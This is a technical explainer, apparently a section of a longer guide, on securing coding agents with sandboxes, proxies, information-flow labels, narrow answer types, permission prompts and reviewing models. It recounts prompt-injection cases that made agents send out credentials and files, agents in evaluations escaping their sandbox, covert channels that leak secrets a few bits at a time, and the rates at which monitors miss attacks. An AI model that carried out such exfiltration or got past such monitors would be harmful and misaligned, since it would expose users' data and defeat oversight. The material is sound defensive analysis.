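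The sandbox can also fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around their isolation through shared infrastructure. They then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A sandbox can stop some attacks that labels would let through. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and post them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. FIDES would normally label a prompt from the user as trusted, so its either-or rule would allow the post. A sandbox that blocked the address or hid the credentials file would have stopped the attack.

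### What a list of allowed sites leaves out

Many programming tasks need some network access, for example to install packages, so developers usually add a list of allowed sites. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company lets its own Codex agents contact expected sites and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Claude Cowork's list of approved addresses had to include Anthropic's servers, because the product can't work without them. An outside researcher showed how an attacker could exploit this with a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

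Anthropic concluded that approving a site means approving everything a program can do there. Its new proxy accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so the attacker's key no longer works. The proxy controls whose account receives the data, but it doesn't restrict which data is sent.

Network rules can be much more detailed than a list of sites. One example in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* lets two programs create and edit issues in a particular GitHub repository but not change its code. If that repository is public, either program could still paste customers.csv into an issue.

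The same limit applies to `report.py`. A rule can allow Python to send a POST request to `example.org/totals`. The request has the same program, site, method and path whether it contains a total of public prices or a list of customers. To block only the customer list, the proxy would need a record of where the data came from, which labels provide.

A developer can get part of the benefit of labels by using several sandboxes. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for workloads that must not share data. Ana could use one sandbox with web access and no private files, and another with private files and no network. No program in the first could leak her files, whatever it did. But if a task needs both the web and the files, data has to pass between the sandboxes, and that transfer needs its own rule.

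### Keeping credentials outside

A script may need to use an access key without needing to know it. NVIDIA's *Providers* describes how OpenShell separates the two:

1. The user stores the real key outside the sandbox.
2. The agent's environment contains a meaningless placeholder instead of the key.
3. A program puts the placeholder in a web request, as it would a real key.
4. The proxy checks the request, replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request.

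If the proxy finds a placeholder that it can't resolve, it rejects the request. It has to decrypt the traffic to replace placeholders, and it replaces them only in a request's headers and address, so a service that expects the key in the body needs another arrangement.

A hostile script can't steal a key that never enters the sandbox, even by encoding it or leaking it one bit at a time. But the script can still use the key while it runs. If the key allows deleting a repository and the network rules permit the request, the proxy will add the real key to the deletion request. The key should have as few permissions as possible. Claude Cowork's session token is restricted this way, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own login.

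This works for passwords because the script never has to compute with them, but not for the customer file, because report.py has to read the sales figures to add them up.

### Letting out a few bits

A sandboxed script can read the customer file if only a small answer leaves the sandbox. An answer with N possible values reveals at most log₂ N bits, and one bit is enough to halve a list of equally likely possibilities. The table applies this to a four-digit PIN, which has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits.

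| Permitted answer | Possible values | Most it can reveal | Answers needed to reveal any PIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit | 14 |
| One of 16 choices | 16 | 4 bits | 4 |
| A whole number from 0 to 999,999 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 1 |
| Text of exactly 100 keyboard characters | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 bits | 1 |
| Text of any length | Unlimited | No limit | 1 |

Repeated answers add up. A series of k answers can take Nᵏ forms, so it reveals at most

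log₂(Nᵏ) = k · log₂ N bits.

This holds even if each question depends on the earlier answers. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 8,192 PINs, but 14 are enough because they can distinguish 16,384. A 128-bit encryption key would take 128 yes-or-no answers, or 32 answers chosen from 16 options. An agent can ask that many questions in minutes, so limiting the size of each answer does little to protect a secret unless the total is also limited.

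The software that releases an answer has to count every difference an observer can detect. If a script can answer "yes", answer "no" or crash, it has three possible outcomes and can reveal up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Treating a crash as "no" removes the third outcome, and releasing every answer at a fixed time stops the script from signalling through delays. If the answer is a number, the software should parse it and write it out again, since a script could otherwise hide information in extra zeros or spaces.

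An answer from non-hostile code usually reveals much less than the maximum. Quantitative information flow, the theory that *GIF* builds on, measures leakage by how much an observation reduces uncertainty about a secret. Asking "Is the PIN 4711?" reduces the uncertainty by only about 0.0015 bits on average, because the answer is almost always no. That average offers little protection against hostile code, which can be written to ask whichever question reveals the most, so the safe figure for an unchecked script is the maximum.

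For Ana's total, the maximum is not very reassuring. If the system releases any whole number below a million, a hostile report.py could post a PIN instead of the total, and the number might look plausible. The limit does prevent the script from posting the whole customer file at once.

### Budgets for repeated releases

*MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that limits both individual messages between agents and their combined effect. Suppose one agent knows why a user is busy and another needs only a meeting time. The developer lists the messages that the first agent might send, such as a full explanation, a summary or one free slot. The system sends the least risky one that still lets the second agent do its job. Each message comes with rules about who may receive it, for what purpose, and whether anyone may forward or store it.

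A version with a budget also estimates how much each message adds to what the recipient could work out from all earlier ones. It refuses a message if the added risk is too high or the running total would exceed a limit B. If no message is acceptable, the system can ask the user, give up, or have a trusted program do the computation.

The budget is only as reliable as the risk estimate, which may come from written rules or a trained model. Counting bits is cruder but needs no risk estimate. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a system that uses both approaches. It searches outgoing data for known secrets and limits the total information that data can carry, in case the agent has encoded a secret in a way the search misses.

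A limit on capacity is useful because people and models are poor judges of which outputs contain a secret. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026), researchers put a PIN in a model's context and had it generate unrelated lists of numbers. From about 20 lists, after strict filtering, they recovered 48% of the PINs exactly and had the PIN among their top five guesses 72% of the time. No attacker had told the model to leak anything. The method requires calculating how likely the same model is to produce each list, and the researchers tested only small models with public weights.

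This is a problem for systems that have a model approve each release. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system where a separate model compares the agent's proposed output with the protected records and releases the output only if the two are unrelated in meaning. Such a model would probably approve a list of random-looking numbers.

### Safe from instructions, but not necessarily true

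Narrow types also limit what an attacker can do to the agent, which is why a FIDES policy may accept an untrusted yes or no but block free text. FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, and Costa and colleagues order types by how much they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string,

where a bool is a yes or no and an enum is a choice from a fixed list. Accepting an untrusted answer because its type is narrow is a limited form of endorsement. If the answer came from secret data, sending it to someone who may not read that data is a limited form of declassification.

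*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents built this way, for shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and may pass on only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices the developer has approved. The bug-fixing agent, for example, learns the bug's file, line and type but never reads the bug report. These values can't spell out a new instruction, and no injection succeeded against any of the three agents. The researchers also limit the length of lists, because an attacker could otherwise encode text as a long series of numbers.

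The numbers can still be wrong. The shopping agent receives a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly each review supports a product. A hostile review can't make the agent buy something else by giving it an order, but it may get the quarantined model to return a 10 for a bad product. Jacob and colleagues explicitly leave such misleading inputs out of scope. The harm from a false answer depends on what the agent does with it. If the agent pays an invoice whenever the answer is "yes", an attacker who controls that single bit can get the invoice paid.

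A type that is safe against injected instructions may still be useless for protecting secrets. A whole number without an upper limit can encode an entire file, so Ana's script would need a narrow range as well as a numeric type.

For code, the most natural narrow answer is whether a program succeeded. A sandbox could run `make test` on private data and return only "passed" or "failed". That is enough to decide whether to keep a change, but to fix a failed test, an agent usually needs the error message, which is free text.

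### What a person approves

When neither a sandbox nor a narrow answer is enough, the agent has to ask Ana. If she allows report.py to post its total, she declassifies the total, because people who aren't allowed to read customers.csv will see it. She also endorses the request, because a web page may have caused it. To decide well, she needs to know what the message contains and whether it serves the task she set, neither of which she can learn from a prompt that shows only `python report.py`.

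PRUDENTIA lets a user endorse a document once and then act on it many times, but Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a similar one-time approval for releasing secrets. Whether a secret may be released depends on the situation, so the user is asked about each message. Ana might be willing to send the total to her accountant but not to post it on a public site.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts in early 2026 and 97% by August. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so these figures don't show that users were careless. They also don't show whether users refused the dangerous commands. A user who approves 93% of 1,000 prompts refuses 70, and if five of the 1,000 were dangerous, those refusals could include all five or none.

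Better evidence comes from Anthropic's study of paid testers, who refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This suggests that people could answer prompts better if they saw fewer of them.

People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But users can reject a plan for reasons other than safety, so the gap doesn't prove that they would spot an attack in a plan.

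Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. These rules often allowed any command that starts Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A sandbox is a safer way to reduce interruptions, and Claude Code's sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

### Letting a model approve

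Both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a model that reviews an agent's actions in the user's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's version with 10,000 actions by Codex. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and asked the user about the other three, so the user made three decisions instead of 720.

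The companies' own tests from early 2026 show how often the reviewers missed something. The tests differ, so they don't show which product is better.

| Reviewer | Test | Missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17 |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7 |
| Codex's Auto-review | Artificial actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7 |
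| Codex's Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7 |

Auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate, partly because auto mode did not check file edits inside the project.

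Later results are better, but not always because of the reviewer. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against its newest models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded without a reviewer, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection. A reviewer made a clearer difference in Codex, where Auto-review reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

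A reviewing model is a reasonable replacement for someone who clicks "approve" on everything, but it can't provide the guarantee that information-flow control aims for, because each wrong approval lets a forbidden flow through. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a guarantee of security and that testers misled it. Auto-review also never reviews what happens inside the sandbox. Willison prefers a sandbox with fixed limits for the same reason, and pointed out in March 2026 that auto mode let agents install a project's listed packages by default, so it would not stop an attack through a compromised package.

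### Planning so that fewer approvals are needed

An agent can avoid some approvals by planning around the labels. PRUDENTIA's model already knows the labels and policies. Before it reads an untrusted variable, it has to explain why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. It can then choose the cheaper option:

- If consequential calls will follow, it asks the user to endorse the data once.
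- If it only needs to show the user something, such as a password-reset link from an email, it reads the data without asking. The context becomes untrusted, but no later step needs it to be trusted.

The table shows how many approvals and endorsements each agent needed in total for the AgentDojo tasks it completed, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
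| Basic agent, asks before every consequential call | 59.4 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 52.0 |
| Basic agent with labels, asks only when a check fails | 39.4 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 7.8 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 23.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed less than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES. When allowed one approval per task, it completed 79.5% of tasks, almost as many as with unlimited approvals. With GPT-4o, however, PRUDENTIA needed three times as many approvals as FIDES and completed fewer tasks when no approvals were allowed. Planning around labels apparently requires a fairly capable model. It also costs more: with GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA cost between 1.9 and 2.5 times as much as FIDES.

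Kolluri and colleagues tested only tools whose effects are known in advance, but an agent with a shell could plan in a similar way. It could compute and post the price total before it reads the web page or opens customers.csv, and leave any work that combines them until last. The agent will sometimes guess wrong about which files a command opens. If the system checks the label independently, as Flowsh does, a wrong guess leads to a blocked request or an extra prompt.
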